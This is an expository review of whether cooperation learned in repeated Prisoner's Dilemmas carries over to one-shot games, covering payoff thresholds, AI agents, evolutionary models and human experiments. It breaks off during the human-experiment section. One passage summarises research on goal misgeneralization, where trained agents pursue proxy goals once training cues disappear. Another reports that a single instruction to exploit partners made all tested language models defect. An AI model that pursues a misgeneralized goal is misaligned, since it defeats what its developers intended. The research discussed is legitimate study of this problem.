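# Does cooperation learned in repeated games carry over to one-shot games and new settings?

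## The games, and what would count as transfer

In a repeated game, the same partners play many rounds. People and computer programs can learn to cooperate in such games because a player whose partner defects in one round can punish them in the next. Game theorists, experimental economists and AI researchers have asked whether cooperation learned this way carries over to situations with no next round.

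Researchers speak of transfer when behaviour learned in one setting appears in another without further training. For example, an experimenter might take an agent that has played thousands of rounds with familiar partners, cooperating in nearly all of them, and tell it that it will now play a single round with a stranger. The two will never meet again, nobody else will learn what the agent did, and defecting earns more points. If the agent cooperates anyway, its training may have given it a disposition, meaning a tendency to act in a certain way across settings. If it defects, its earlier cooperation was probably a tactic that was worthwhile in the training game but is not here. Whether its choice is evidence of transfer depends on what the agent could have learned and on what it would have done without training.

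### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the threat of retaliation

The usual testing ground is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate. Four payoffs define it: T, the temptation to defect against a cooperator; R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; and S, the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the values 5, 3, 1 and 0 in the 1980s, and they have become standard. The agent's points are then:

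| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 (R) | 0 (S) |
| Agent defects | 5 (T) | 1 (P) |

In a one-shot game, two players play once, with no later round in which either can reward or punish the other. Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects, so the player does not have to guess what the partner will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs for this argument to hold.

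Now let another round follow each round with probability δ, the continuation probability. Suppose also that the partner retaliates permanently: it cooperates until the agent's first defection and defects ever after. An agent that always cooperates with this partner can expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

An agent that defects at once gets T in the first round and P in every later one, which comes to

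T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

Defecting gains 2 points now and loses 2 in each later round, so it breaks even when the expected number of later rounds is one, which happens at a continuation probability of 0.5. *Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter with the same payoffs, gives an example on each side of this threshold. Cooperating with the unforgiving partner averages 3 points a round in both examples, while constant defection averages 4 at a continuation probability of 1/4 and 2 at 3/4.

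The threshold also depends on how harshly the partner punishes, and milder punishment raises it. Tit-for-tat, the strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, resumes cooperating one round after the agent does. An agent facing it can therefore alternate, earning 5 points by defecting and then 0 by cooperating while tit-for-tat retaliates. Steady cooperation does at least as well as alternating only when δ is at least (T − R) / (R − S), or 2/3 with these payoffs.

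This derivation doesn't assume any concern for the partner. When δ is zero, the later rounds drop out of both sums, leaving a payoff of 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating.

Repeating the game does not sustain cooperation if both players know how many rounds they will play. No rounds follow the last one, so it is in effect a one-shot game and both players defect. In the round before, each knows that the other will defect next whatever happens now, so neither gains by cooperating and both defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Theorists call this backward induction.

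The argument for defecting in every round of a game of known length rests on demanding assumptions about what the players believe about each other. If a player thinks its partner might be playing tit-for-tat, both can rationally cooperate until close to the end, and people in long games of known length do not defect much until the last few rounds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. In the last round, however, defection earns the most points whatever the agent believes about its partner, as *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) points out. An agent that wants only points may therefore have good reason to cooperate in the fourth round of ten, but not in the tenth if it has been told that the game ends there.

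The distinction between repeated and one-shot play dates from the game's origin in 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a hundred rounds. The pair did not settle into constant defection, but the mathematician John Nash commented that this did not make defection irrational in a one-shot version.

### Four rules that fit the same record

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. If an agent remembers only the previous round, five numbers describe its policy: the probability of cooperating in the first round, and the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A long run of mutual cooperation involves only two of these, the probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after mutual cooperation. The other three could take almost any value without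 changing the recorded moves.

Pal and colleagues obtained these five numbers for language models by asking each model fifty times what it would do in each situation. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o both always cooperated in the first round and after mutual cooperation, so two copies of either model playing each other would cooperate in every round. After a round in which both players had defected, however, Claude always cooperated and GPT-4o never did.

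A trained agent usually observes much more than the last round. It may see labels, instructions, round numbers and a long history, and its rule could depend on any of these. Suppose the training record consists of thousands of rounds of mutual cooperation, with a continuation probability of 0.9 and the cooperative action always labelled A. At least four rules fit that record perfectly.

The agent may have learned tit-for-tat, the simplest form of conditional cooperation (cooperating only with those who have cooperated). An agent using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. In a one-shot game there is no last move to copy, so the agent cooperates with the stranger, because its rule gives the same opening move whether or not more rounds follow.

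Or the agent may have learned to maximise its long-run points, which at 0.9 means cooperating with any partner who retaliates, but means defecting when there is no later round. Such an agent defects because the same calculation now has a different answer, not because it has forgotten anything or been confused by the new setting.

The agent may have come to value the partner's points, counting each as worth *k* of its own. If it expects the stranger to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*k* to it and defecting is worth 5, so it cooperates when *k* is at least 2/3. If it expects the stranger to defect, cooperating is worth 5*k* and defecting is worth 1 + *k*, so it cooperates when *k* is at least 1/4. An agent with a *k* above 2/3 therefore cooperates whatever it expects, but weaker concern for the partner does not guarantee cooperation in a one-shot game. At a *k* of 0.5, the agent cooperates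 with a stranger it expects to defect but defects against one it expects to cooperate. This is because cooperating gives up 1 point to give the partner 4 in the first case, and gives up 2 to give the partner 3 in the second.

Finally, the agent may always choose the action called A. It then cooperates with the stranger as long as A is still the cooperative action, but defects if the experimenter swaps the labels.

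Three of these four rules lead to cooperation in the plain one-shot game (given enough concern, in the case of the agent that values the partner's points). A cooperative answer there is thus weak evidence that the agent has any regard for strangers. Two more tests are enough to pull the rules apart:

| Learned rule | One-shot game, same labels | One-shot game, labels swapped | Announced last round, after the partner has defected |
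|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the partner's last move | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Maximise long-run points | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Value the partner's points (*k* above 2/3) | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Always choose A | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |

Real agents need not follow any of these rules exactly, and a neural network could easily blend them. More varied training can rule out some of the rules. If the labels change from game to game during training, an agent that always chooses A will do badly. If some partners defect and the agent learns to defect in return, its behaviour no longer fits strong concern for every partner. But copying the last move and maximising long-run points can remain hard to tell apart as long as another round may always follow in the training games.

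Reward in training can't show which rule an agent has learned, because rules that produce the same moves earn the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that could still get through the levels of a game but stopped pursuing the coins it had been rewarded for, once features that had accompanied reward in training no longer occurred together. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) offers a closer parallel. Its agents moved through a small grid world where they could collect apples, which brought reward, or shields, which protected them from monsters. Some agents trained only on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In those episodes, an agent that always preferred shields would do about as well as one that preferred them only while monsters remained, and the two goals led to different behavior only after the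 monsters were gone. In a repeated game, retaliation plays the monsters' role because it makes cooperation useful. If retaliation was possible in every recorded game, we can't tell from the record how the agent would act without it.

With language models, reading the training data may not help much either. According to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model on a narrower task) can reliably instil a disposition that the data never state, even when the data look like ordinary instruction-following. How far a fine-tuned behaviour spreads also seems to depend on context. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) attributes the spread to how the persona evoked by the training context compares with the model's default persona. In the toy models of *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*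 (2026), training on the reason for a behaviour could make it generalize better than training on examples alone. A repeated game supplies moves and scores but no reasons, so cooperation learned in one may transfer only narrowly. The evidence for this is weak, because those experiments tested learning from written examples, not from reward.

### Reasons to cooperate when defection pays

An agent that cooperates in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma may be doing so deliberately rather than misapplying a habit. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes three reasons for deliberate cooperation: kindness, correlation and reciprocity. In his example, two civilisations glimpse each other once through a wormhole and each picks a player. Cooperating exposes a player to a 1% chance of dying, while defecting exposes the other player to a 2% chance.

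The familiar reason to cooperate is kindness. A player who values the other's survival more than half as much as its own should cooperate, since half of 2% is 1%. This player is the same as the agent that values its partner's points, but with different numbers.

If two players reason alike, one player's decision to cooperate is evidence that the other will cooperate too. Christiano measures this correlation as the probability that the other player cooperates given that I cooperate, minus the probability that they cooperate given that I defect. In the wormhole case, a difference above one half is enough to justify cooperating. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose that the partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability *m*. Cooperating then has an expected value of 3*m* and defecting one of 5(1 − *m*) + *m*, so cooperating has the higher expected value when *m* exceeds 5/7,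 or about 71%.

Many philosophers reject this reasoning because my choice does not cause the other player's, and I earn more by defecting whatever the other player does. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out the dispute for the extreme case of a partner who is an exact replica. The two sides disagree about whether a rational agent should consider what its action is evidence of or only what it causes, and both positions still have defenders.

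In Christiano's sense of reciprocity, a player might cooperate only with those it predicts will cooperate with it. An agent facing such a player has reason to be the kind of agent that others predict will cooperate. This resembles tit-for-tat, except that the player responds to a prediction instead of its partner's last move. It requires the players to understand each other very well, and Christiano doubts that it gives them much motive by itself if they can predict each other no better than people can today. But the three reasons can add up. In the simplest version of the wormhole case, a player should cooperate once the three quantities together exceed one half, even if none does alone.

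Software can come closer to these conditions than people can. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) analyses a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which two players each submit a policy, and each policy receives a single noisy number indicating how different the two policies are. A policy can cooperate when the number is below a threshold and defect otherwise. Under suitable noise, full cooperation is an equilibrium, because a player who lowers its threshold to defect more often also makes its policy less similar to the other one, which leads the other policy to defect more often too. Policies that started at random and repeatedly adapted to each other generally ended in mutual defection. They reached partial cooperation after being pretrained to cooperate with copies and defect against random policies.

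This matters for interpreting test results because many experiments use self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself. A copy's choices are about as closely correlated with the agent's own as any partner's could be, so an agent that cooperates with its copy in a one-shot game might still have a good reason to defect against a stranger.

### What a test can change

The mildest changes are to the surface of the game, such as new names for the actions, a new story or new payoffs. Even these can alter the incentives. In one series of games, Pal and colleagues paid 10 points for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating with a defector, 10 + *x* for defecting against a cooperator and *x* for mutual defection. The retaliation threshold is *x*/10, so raising *x* from 2 to 8 raises the required continuation probability from 0.2 to 0.8. An agent that stops cooperating as *x* rises may have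 failed to transfer a disposition, or it may have responded correctly to the new incentives.

A test can also pair the agent with an unfamiliar program or a person instead of a copy of itself or a partner from training. In a repeated game, a new partner can retaliate, so an agent that maximises long-run points still has reason to cooperate once it works out how the new partner responds.

Changing the game means moving from the Prisoner's Dilemma to another social dilemma, a game where individual incentives pull against the outcome that is best for the group. In a public goods game, players keep their points or put them into a pool that grows and is then split equally among everyone, including those who contributed nothing. In a stag hunt, a player earns more by cooperating with a cooperator than by defecting against one (4 points rather than 3, in a typical version). A purely selfish agent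 will therefore cooperate if it trusts its partner to do the same, so cooperation that carries over to a stag hunt is not evidence that the agent is willing to give anything up.

The remaining change is to remove future rounds, which an experimenter can do with a one-shot game or an announced last round, or approach gradually by lowering the continuation probability. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) isolated this change in *Coopshift* by giving language models the same payoffs, past records and round number, and varying only the instructions about the future. In one version, they told the models that the interaction would end after the current round. In the other, they told them that there was a 99% chance of another round, that actions would be visible later, and that the goal was long-run points.

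An out-of-distribution test uses situations that differ in kind from those seen in training. New payoff numbers hardly qualify, but a one-shot game clearly does for an agent that has only played repeated games. Most studies of AI agents, however, test transfer from one repeated game to another. They change the wording, the partner or the dilemma, but players can still retaliate in later rounds. Cooperation in such a test can rule out a habit tied to one label, but it does not show whether the agent is disposed to cooperate or has learned to recognize when cooperating is in its interest.

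### The need for an untrained control

Suppose a language model cooperates in 70% of one-shot games after being trained on repeated games. To tell whether the training raised that rate, we need to know how often the same model cooperated beforehand, because language models often cooperate without such training. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) cites an early example from previous work, in which GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, cooperated in 65% of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, nearly double the human rate.

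More recent models still show this tendency. Four of the five that Pal and colleagues tested cooperated in every first round, although the prompt called the actions L and R and avoided the usual language of the game. All but GPT-5 cooperated even in an announced last round. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, small open models not trained on these games cooperated 61% of the time in a declared final round of a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma. If the model in the example had started at that rate, its training would account for 9 percentage points of its cooperation, not 70.

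The baseline has to be the exact checkpoint (the saved state of the model) from which the game training began, not an average over other models. The 61% average comes with a standard deviation of about 22 points between model families, and the stages of a single family can differ just as widely. When copies of a model played 200 rounds of the same dilemma with a long history in view, models fresh from pretraining cooperated about 54% of the time, models fine-tuned on demonstrations about 14%, and models with further preference or reward training about 10%. The 54% hardly changed with the payoffs, so it may reflect something close to random choice. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* applies the same standard to fine-tuning in general, requiring each dataset to induce its behaviour more often than the untuned model showed it.

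The trained and untrained models also have to get the same prompt, because a difference in wording alone could make them behave differently. Pal and colleagues found that adding one sentence that told the model to exploit the other agent as much as possible made all five models defect in nearly every situation.

If the untrained model already cooperates every time, training cannot raise the cooperation rate, so even a perfect control is of little use. The experimenter then has to look for payoffs, partners or instructions under which the untrained model defects, and run the test under those conditions.

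## Evolutionary models in which one-shot cooperation arises from repeated play

In the earlier example, the experimenter told the agent that no later round would follow. Agents outside the laboratory rarely get such clear notice, and a learner that cannot tell one-shot from repeated encounters has to act the same way in both. Some evolutionary theorists argue that such a learner often does best by cooperating, which would make one-shot cooperation a by-product of repeated play. They test this in simulated populations where natural selection replaces training, so agents that earn more points leave more copies of themselves.

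### The cheaper mistake

These models usually reduce the Prisoner's Dilemma to two numbers. A player who cooperates pays a cost *c* to give the partner a larger benefit *b*, and a player who defects pays and gives nothing. Suppose an agent meets a partner who plays tit-for-tat. With probability *p* the encounter repeats and lasts *n* rounds on average, counting the first. Otherwise it ends after one round. The agent has to choose between tit-for-tat and constant defection without knowing which kind of encounter it is in. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *n* = 5, it can expect these totals:

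| | Encounter is one-shot | Encounter repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays tit-for-tat | *b* − *c* = 2 | *n*(*b* − *c*) = 10 |
| Agent always defects | *b* = 3 | *b* = 3 |

Cooperating in a one-shot encounter wastes *c*, or 1 point. Defecting in a repeated one forfeits *n*(*b* − *c*) − *b*, or 7 points, because the partner stops cooperating after the first round. Weighting each mistake by its probability, cooperation pays when

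*p*[*n*(*b* − *c*) − *b*] > (1 − *p*)*c*.

Here that means 7*p* > 1 − *p*, so *p* must exceed 1/8. An agent that is 87% sure it will never see its partner again should still cooperate.

The condition can also be written as *p*(*n* − 1)(*b* − *c*) > *c*, which compares the expected value of later cooperation with the cost of cooperating now. Longer relationships lower the threshold quickly, to 1/18 if repeated encounters average ten rounds and to 1/198 if they average a hundred.

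If only a share *q* of partners play tit-for-tat in repeated encounters and the rest always defect, *qp* replaces *p* in the condition. When half of partners play tit-for-tat, *p* must exceed 1/4, and when none do, no value of *p* is high enough. The argument can therefore explain why agents would cooperate in one-shot games when their partners in repeated games reciprocate, but it does not explain how reciprocation first arose.

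### Simulated evolution with unreliable cues

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, put this reasoning into a simulation. In each generation, 500 agents paired up at random and played either a one-shot or a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent saw a number that tended to be higher when the game was repeated, but the ranges for the two games overlapped, so agents could never be sure which one they were playing. Agents that chose to cooperate played tit-for-tat, and the rest defected in every round. Agents reproduced in proportion to their earnings, with occasional small mutations, for 10,000 generations.

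In one set of simulations, agents used the cue and the true frequency of each game to work out which game was more likely. Their probability of cooperating when they believed a game was one-shot started near zero and then evolved. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and half of all games one-shot, this belief was wrong 16% of the time when the cue was of medium quality. Agents who believed a game was one-shot evolved to cooperate 87% of the time when repeated games averaged five rounds, and 96% when they averaged ten. With a better cue, the belief was wrong only 7% of the time, but agents still cooperated 47% of the time when repeated games averaged ten rounds.

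Cooperation could get started in these runs because the first generation already met the condition derived above. With five rounds, the threshold is 12.5%. First-generation agents defected whenever they believed a game was one-shot, which happened in 16% of repeated games, so 84% of partners in those games cooperated. Multiplying 16% by 84% gives about 13.4%, just above the threshold, and the advantage of cooperating grew as more agents cooperated.

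In another set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, and evolution adjusted how much evidence they needed before treating a game as repeated. With the medium cue and modest benefits, they evolved to cooperate in about 60% of one-shot games and defect in only 1% of repeated games.

The simulations covered benefits from 1.5 to 10 times the cost, repeated games averaging 2 to 100 rounds, and populations in which 10% to 90% of pairs played one-shot games. One-shot cooperation evolved across most of this range. It failed mainly where benefits were small and games short, conditions in which cooperation is not advantageous even in games known to repeat. It also persisted in a version in which agents defected by accident 5% of the time and their partners never forgave them, though it fell substantially when 90% of games were one-shot.

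These agents' ancestors had played one-shot games in every generation. Selection favoured cooperation in those games because the agents could not reliably tell them apart from repeated games, which also occurred in their environment. This is a weaker kind of transfer than cooperation in an out-of-distribution test, where a habit formed in repeated games would have to carry over to unfamiliar conditions.

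### Paying to find out

Delton and colleagues' agents receive unreliable information about whether a game is one-shot, without losing any payoff. In Bear and Rand's (2016) *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*, agents can get accurate information by giving up some payoff. They can act on intuition, which gives the same response in every game, or deliberate, which reveals whether the game is one-shot. The payoff lost by deliberating varies from one encounter to the next, and each agent inherits a limit on how much it will give up. The model represents a repeated game with a single set of payoffs: each player gets *b* − *c* if both cooperate and zero otherwise, since a conditional cooperator soon stops helping a defector.

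Selection favours intuitive defectors, which never deliberate, if few games repeat, and dual-process cooperators if enough do. Dual-process cooperators cooperate by intuition but defect when deliberation shows that the game is one-shot. Defecting in a one-shot game saves them *c*, and a game is one-shot with probability 1 − *p*, so they should deliberate whenever the payoff they give up to do so is below (1 − *p*)*c*. An agent surrounded by intuitive defectors gains nothing by deliberating, because even if it learns that the game repeats, cooperating alone earns it zero.

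With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and deliberation costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, dual-process cooperators earn more than the other kind once *p* exceeds about 0.3, in a population divided equally between the two. They cooperate in 60% of their one-shot games if 60% of all games repeat, and in 90% if 90% do, because deliberating to detect one-shot games is less worthwhile when those games are rarer. The social heuristics hypothesis, which holds that people bring habits from daily life into laboratory games, rests on similar reasoning.

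Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017) found in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* that agents do not always evolve better intuitions. Their model allowed intuition to respond to cues about the game and deliberation to make mistakes. When games with future consequences were common enough, selection favoured agents that intuitively cooperated in every game, ignoring the available cues.

In Bear and Rand's model, selection never favours agents that defect by intuition and cooperate only after discovering that a game repeats. Jagau and van Veelen (2017), in *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation in cooperation*, showed that these dual-process defectors can also evolve in a more general model, depending on how deliberation costs are distributed.

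For example, suppose *b* is still 4 and *c* is still 1, 30% of games repeat, and agents can deliberate freely half the time and not at all the other half. Among dual-process defectors, half of partners cooperate in a repeated game. An agent that cannot deliberate would, by cooperating, gain an average of 0.3 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.45 points from repeated games and lose 0.7 from one-shot games, so it should defect. Among dual-process cooperators, every partner cooperates in a repeated game, which raises the gain to 0.9 and leaves the loss at 0.7, so the agent should cooperate. Dual-process cooperators therefore cooperate in half of their one-shot games, while dual-process defectors cooperate in none. Both populations can sustain themselves on the same mixture of games, so uncertainty about the game does not by itself determine which default a population will reach.

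### Whether repetition produces cooperation at all

McNally and Tanner questioned the narrow choice of strategies in the simulations by Delton and colleagues, where agents could only play tit-for-tat or always defect. They suggested including hesitant strategies, which defect at first but may cooperate if the game continues. In *Reply to McNally and Tanner*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) answered that adding them would shrink the advantage of cooperating first but not reverse it.

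Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, reproduced the original result with the original two strategies. But one-shot cooperation could almost vanish when the population included other strategies that could invade tit-for-tat.

Such an invasion can begin with tit-for-two-tats, a more forgiving strategy that retaliates only after two defections in a row. It does better than tit-for-tat against suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with a defection and then copies its partner. As forgiving agents spread, suspicious agents gain from defecting unpunished in the first round and eventually take over. Everyone then defects on meeting a new partner, even when both know the relationship will be long.

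In *An independent replication …*, a commentary on Zefferman's work, Delton and Krasnow (2014) replied that their model predicts this outcome. If defection is the best opening move in a long game, a player loses nothing by mistaking a long game for a one-shot game and has no reason to cooperate in either. They had assumed that reciprocity exists and modelled only what uncertainty adds to it. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but their conclusion that one-shot cooperation evolves still depends on cooperation already being the best opening move in repeated games.

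Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, raised two further objections. The first is that the evolved behaviour matches that of an unbiased, rational agent, although Delton and colleagues described their agents as cooperating "irrationally". An agent that cooperates at a 13% chance of repetition, when the threshold is 12.5%, maximises its expected points. It needs neither a bias towards cooperation nor any concern for its partner, and it should defect if the chance falls below the threshold.

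Their other objection is that the agents cannot react to news about how long a relationship will last. When agents can react, one-shot cooperation does not reliably evolve. For example, everyone in a population might defect in the first round and start cooperating if a second round arrives. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and five rounds, each player earns 8 points in a repeated game, instead of the 10 it would earn if everyone cooperated from the start, and loses nothing to strangers it meets only once. A newcomer that cooperates in the first round loses 1 point and gains nothing from it. The large loss from mistaken defection in the original argument depends on partners who will not cooperate after an initial defection.

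Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, challenged the premise that repetition makes cooperation last. In their game, one player sends any part of an endowment to another, who then sends any part of its own endowment back, and the experimenter doubles both transfers. Players can therefore choose how much to cooperate. When the model allowed only simple response rules, cooperative strategies spread and persisted under many conditions. Adding one more parameter to the rules made cooperation collapse, and lengthening relationships from 100 interactions to 1,000 barely helped.

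The extra parameter allowed what Efferson and colleagues call ambiguous reciprocity, which means giving more than an ungenerous partner did but less than a generous one did. When everyone in a population starts with large transfers, it hardly matters how strongly each agent would increase its giving in response to smaller transfers. That trait therefore drifts at random until ambiguous strategies can invade. Strategies that always return less than they received then displace the ambiguous ones.

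Competition between groups did not reliably produce cooperation by itself either. It worked only when few agents migrated, richer groups nearly always won, and the gains from cooperation stayed in the group until it competed. Combining it with repeated play within groups sustained cooperation under a much wider range of conditions. Agents then evolved to be generous to members of their own group and ungenerous to outsiders. The same combination was later used in a tournament between language models.

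Efferson and colleagues compared this prediction with how members of two groups in Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka, played a one-shot version of the game. Players who moved first sent more to members of their own group. Those who moved second tended to raise the level of giving with their own group and lower it with outsiders. Only the model combining repetition and group competition reliably predicted this pattern.

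The experiment supports the combined model over its rivals, but the model does not explain why people would carry a strategy over from repeated to one-shot games. All games within a group were repeated in the combined simulations, so agents never met a fellow member only once. To predict how people would play a one-shot game with a fellow member, Efferson and colleagues had to assume that they would apply the strategy evolved for repeated play.

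### An agent that meets a new game every time

Agents in all these models play one kind of game, and a rule such as tit-for-tat makes sense only when there is a cooperative action to copy. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent for changing games, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values its own points plus its partner's, weighting the partner's by the probability that the partner is also a Bayesian Reciprocator:

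value = own points + (probability that the partner is the same type) × (partner's points).

This probability plays the same role as *k* in the first section, except that it changes with experience. It starts at 0.5, so the agent will give up 1 point to give a stranger 3. If the stranger then refuses to help on similar terms, the probability falls, and once it is below 1/3, the agent no longer makes the same gift. The agent treats refusing someone who has just refused to help as weaker evidence of selfishness than refusing someone who has done nothing wrong.

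A program called the Game Generator created a new problem for every interaction. It varied the number of players, the available actions, and the costs and benefits, and it gave the actions no meaningful labels, so an agent could not succeed by repeating a familiar move, as the agent that always chose A did in the earlier example. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues let Bayesian Reciprocators compete with selfish agents, which value only their own points, and altruists, which value everyone's points equally.

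In the repeated condition, the same players faced a series of different problems, and nobody else saw what they did. Selfish agents dominated when the series had fewer than three interactions. With three or more, Bayesian Reciprocators became the most common type. With nine, they remained the most common even when agents took an unintended action up to about 30% of the time.

In the other condition, no two players met more than once, but others could sometimes watch. Bayesian Reciprocators became the most common type when enough interactions were observed, because they could identify selfish agents before meeting them and withhold help. Selfish agents won when observation was rare, and also under full observation if observers misread at least 7.5% of actions. These were not one-shot games in the sense used here, since future partners could reward or punish what they had seen.

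Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues ran a separate evolutionary competition for each condition, using the same agent design, so no agents moved from repeated games to unobserved one-shot games. The design implies, however, that a Bayesian Reciprocator moved this way would still give up 1 point so that an unobserved stranger gets 3 in a single encounter, because its calculation does not include the number of rounds left. It would cooperate because of how it values a probable fellow cooperator, not because it had mistaken the encounter for a repeated one. But if all encounters were one-shot and unobserved, selfish agents would displace it.

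### The price of telling the games apart

The uncertainty models imply that transfer depends on how much an agent gains by distinguishing one-shot from repeated games, compared with what it gives up to do so. An agent that cooperates by default gains *c* each time it recognises a one-shot game and defects. If *c* is 1, recognising every one-shot game adds an average of 0.5 points per encounter when half of encounters repeat, 0.1 when nine in ten do, and nothing when all of them do. An agent trained only on repeated games therefore has no incentive to learn the distinction, even if it gives up nothing to use the cue.

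A cue also has to be strong enough to change the decision. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1, five rounds and cooperative partners, defection is worthwhile only if the cue lowers the chance of repetition below 12.5%. If repeated games average a hundred rounds, the threshold is about 0.5%. This may help explain why, in the simulations by Delton and colleagues, cue quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in one-shot cooperation, far less than the length of repeated games did. But even their best cue left considerable overlap between one-shot and repeated games, so the result does not show what would happen with near-perfect information.

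An announcement that a game will end after the current round is easy to read and gives an agent nearly perfect information. An agent that fully believes it should set *p* to zero and defect if it cares only about its own points. Delton and colleagues suggest that people who say they believe such an announcement may still act on a less certain, unconscious assessment. An agent trained with reliable announcements would have less reason to doubt them. If it still cooperated, the more likely reasons would be that it had not learned to use the announcement or that it valued something besides its own points.

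## Human experiments that move people from repeated to one-shot games

Experimenters in economics often tell participants that they will deal with an anonymous stranger only once, and many participants still give money away. The social heuristics hypothesis, developed by the psychologist David Rand and colleagues, attributes some of this generosity to habits from daily life, where people meet the same coworkers and neighbours repeatedly and cooperating usually benefits them. According to the hypothesis, people follow these habits without much thought, and overriding them by working through the incentives takes effort.

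If this is right, changing which behavior earns the most in a repeated game should also change how the same people act in a one-shot game afterwards. This effect should be largest among people who tend to go with their first response.

### Twenty minutes of practice

Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, ran this test on 96 students in a Harvard laboratory. Each student played a series of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, changing partners after every game. The continuation probability was 7/8 in one condition, so games averaged eight rounds, and 1/8 in the other, so most games ended after one round. Both conditions paid 4 points for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Defecting against a cooperator paid 5 in the long games and 6 in the short ones.

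By the formula in the first section, cooperation can be worthwhile in the long games if the continuation probability is at least (5 − 4) / (5 − 1), or 1/4. In the short games the threshold is (6 − 4) / (6 − 1), or 2/5. The continuation probability was far above the threshold in the long games and far below it in the short ones. Over a little more than 50 rounds, students cooperated about 71% of the time in the long games and 15% in the short ones. The short-game players received more starting money so that the long-game players would not enter the next stage richer.

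Everyone then made choices in four one-shot games, without feedback and without knowing how their new partners had played. One was a public goods game for four players. In the dictator game, one player divides 100 points with a recipient who has no say. In the trust game, a trustor can send 50 points, which are tripled before they reach a trustee, who decides how much to send back. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a share of 100 points, and both players get nothing if the other player refuses it.

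| Decision | Share transferred after short games | Share transferred after long games |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 9.5% | 22.7% |
| Public goods contribution | 26.2% | 39.5% |
| Trustee's return | 22.1% | 33.7% |
| Trustor's transfer | 46.2% | 54.6% |
| Ultimatum offer | 35.0% | 38.3% |

Students transferred an average of 27.8% across the five decisions after the short games and 37.8% after the long ones. The difference was statistically significant for every decision except the trustors'. The effect was smallest for ultimatum offers, which even a selfish proposer has reason to make.

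None of the test games was a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The partner, the game and the prospect of later rounds all changed between training and test, so it is hard to isolate the effect of removing later rounds. But a habit of choosing a particular label can't explain the results, because the students chose between actions called A and B in training and chose amounts of money in the test.

The carry-over was concentrated among students who made mistakes on a cognitive reflection test, which they took after the games. The test has three arithmetic questions with tempting wrong answers. For example, if mould on a loaf doubles every day and covers it in 12 days, it covers half the loaf after 11 days, not 6. Among the 65 students who got at least one question wrong, long games raised transfers by 16 percentage points. Among the 31 who got all three right, transfers were 3 points lower after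 the long games, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These reflective students were not especially selfish. The regression results imply that they transferred about a third of the money after both short and long games, including roughly 14% in the dictator game, where a purely selfish player gives nothing. The other students transferred about 25% after short games and 41% after long ones. Reflection seems to have made people less sensitive to their recent experience, without leading them to the choice that earned the most. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the reflective group had 31 people and was not randomly assigned.

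In a second experiment, Peysakhovich and Rand gave 122 new participants a similar first stage of about 40 rounds and then let them pay to reduce the earnings of people who had treated others selfishly. Those who had played long games spent about a quarter more to punish the most selfish behaviour. Again, the effect was clear only among the less reflective participants.

### Switching between long and short games

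In *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Arechar, Kouchaki and Rand (2018) ran a more direct test that changed only the continuation probability. Their 168 participants played both long and short games with the same payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0. Half played six long games followed by 21 short ones, and the other half played the short games first. At the switch, participants read new instructions and answered comprehension questions.

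When people moved from long to short games, cooperation fell from 48% in the last round before the switch to 40% in the first round after it, then dropped quickly as they gained experience. When people moved from short to long games, it jumped immediately from 18% to 55%.

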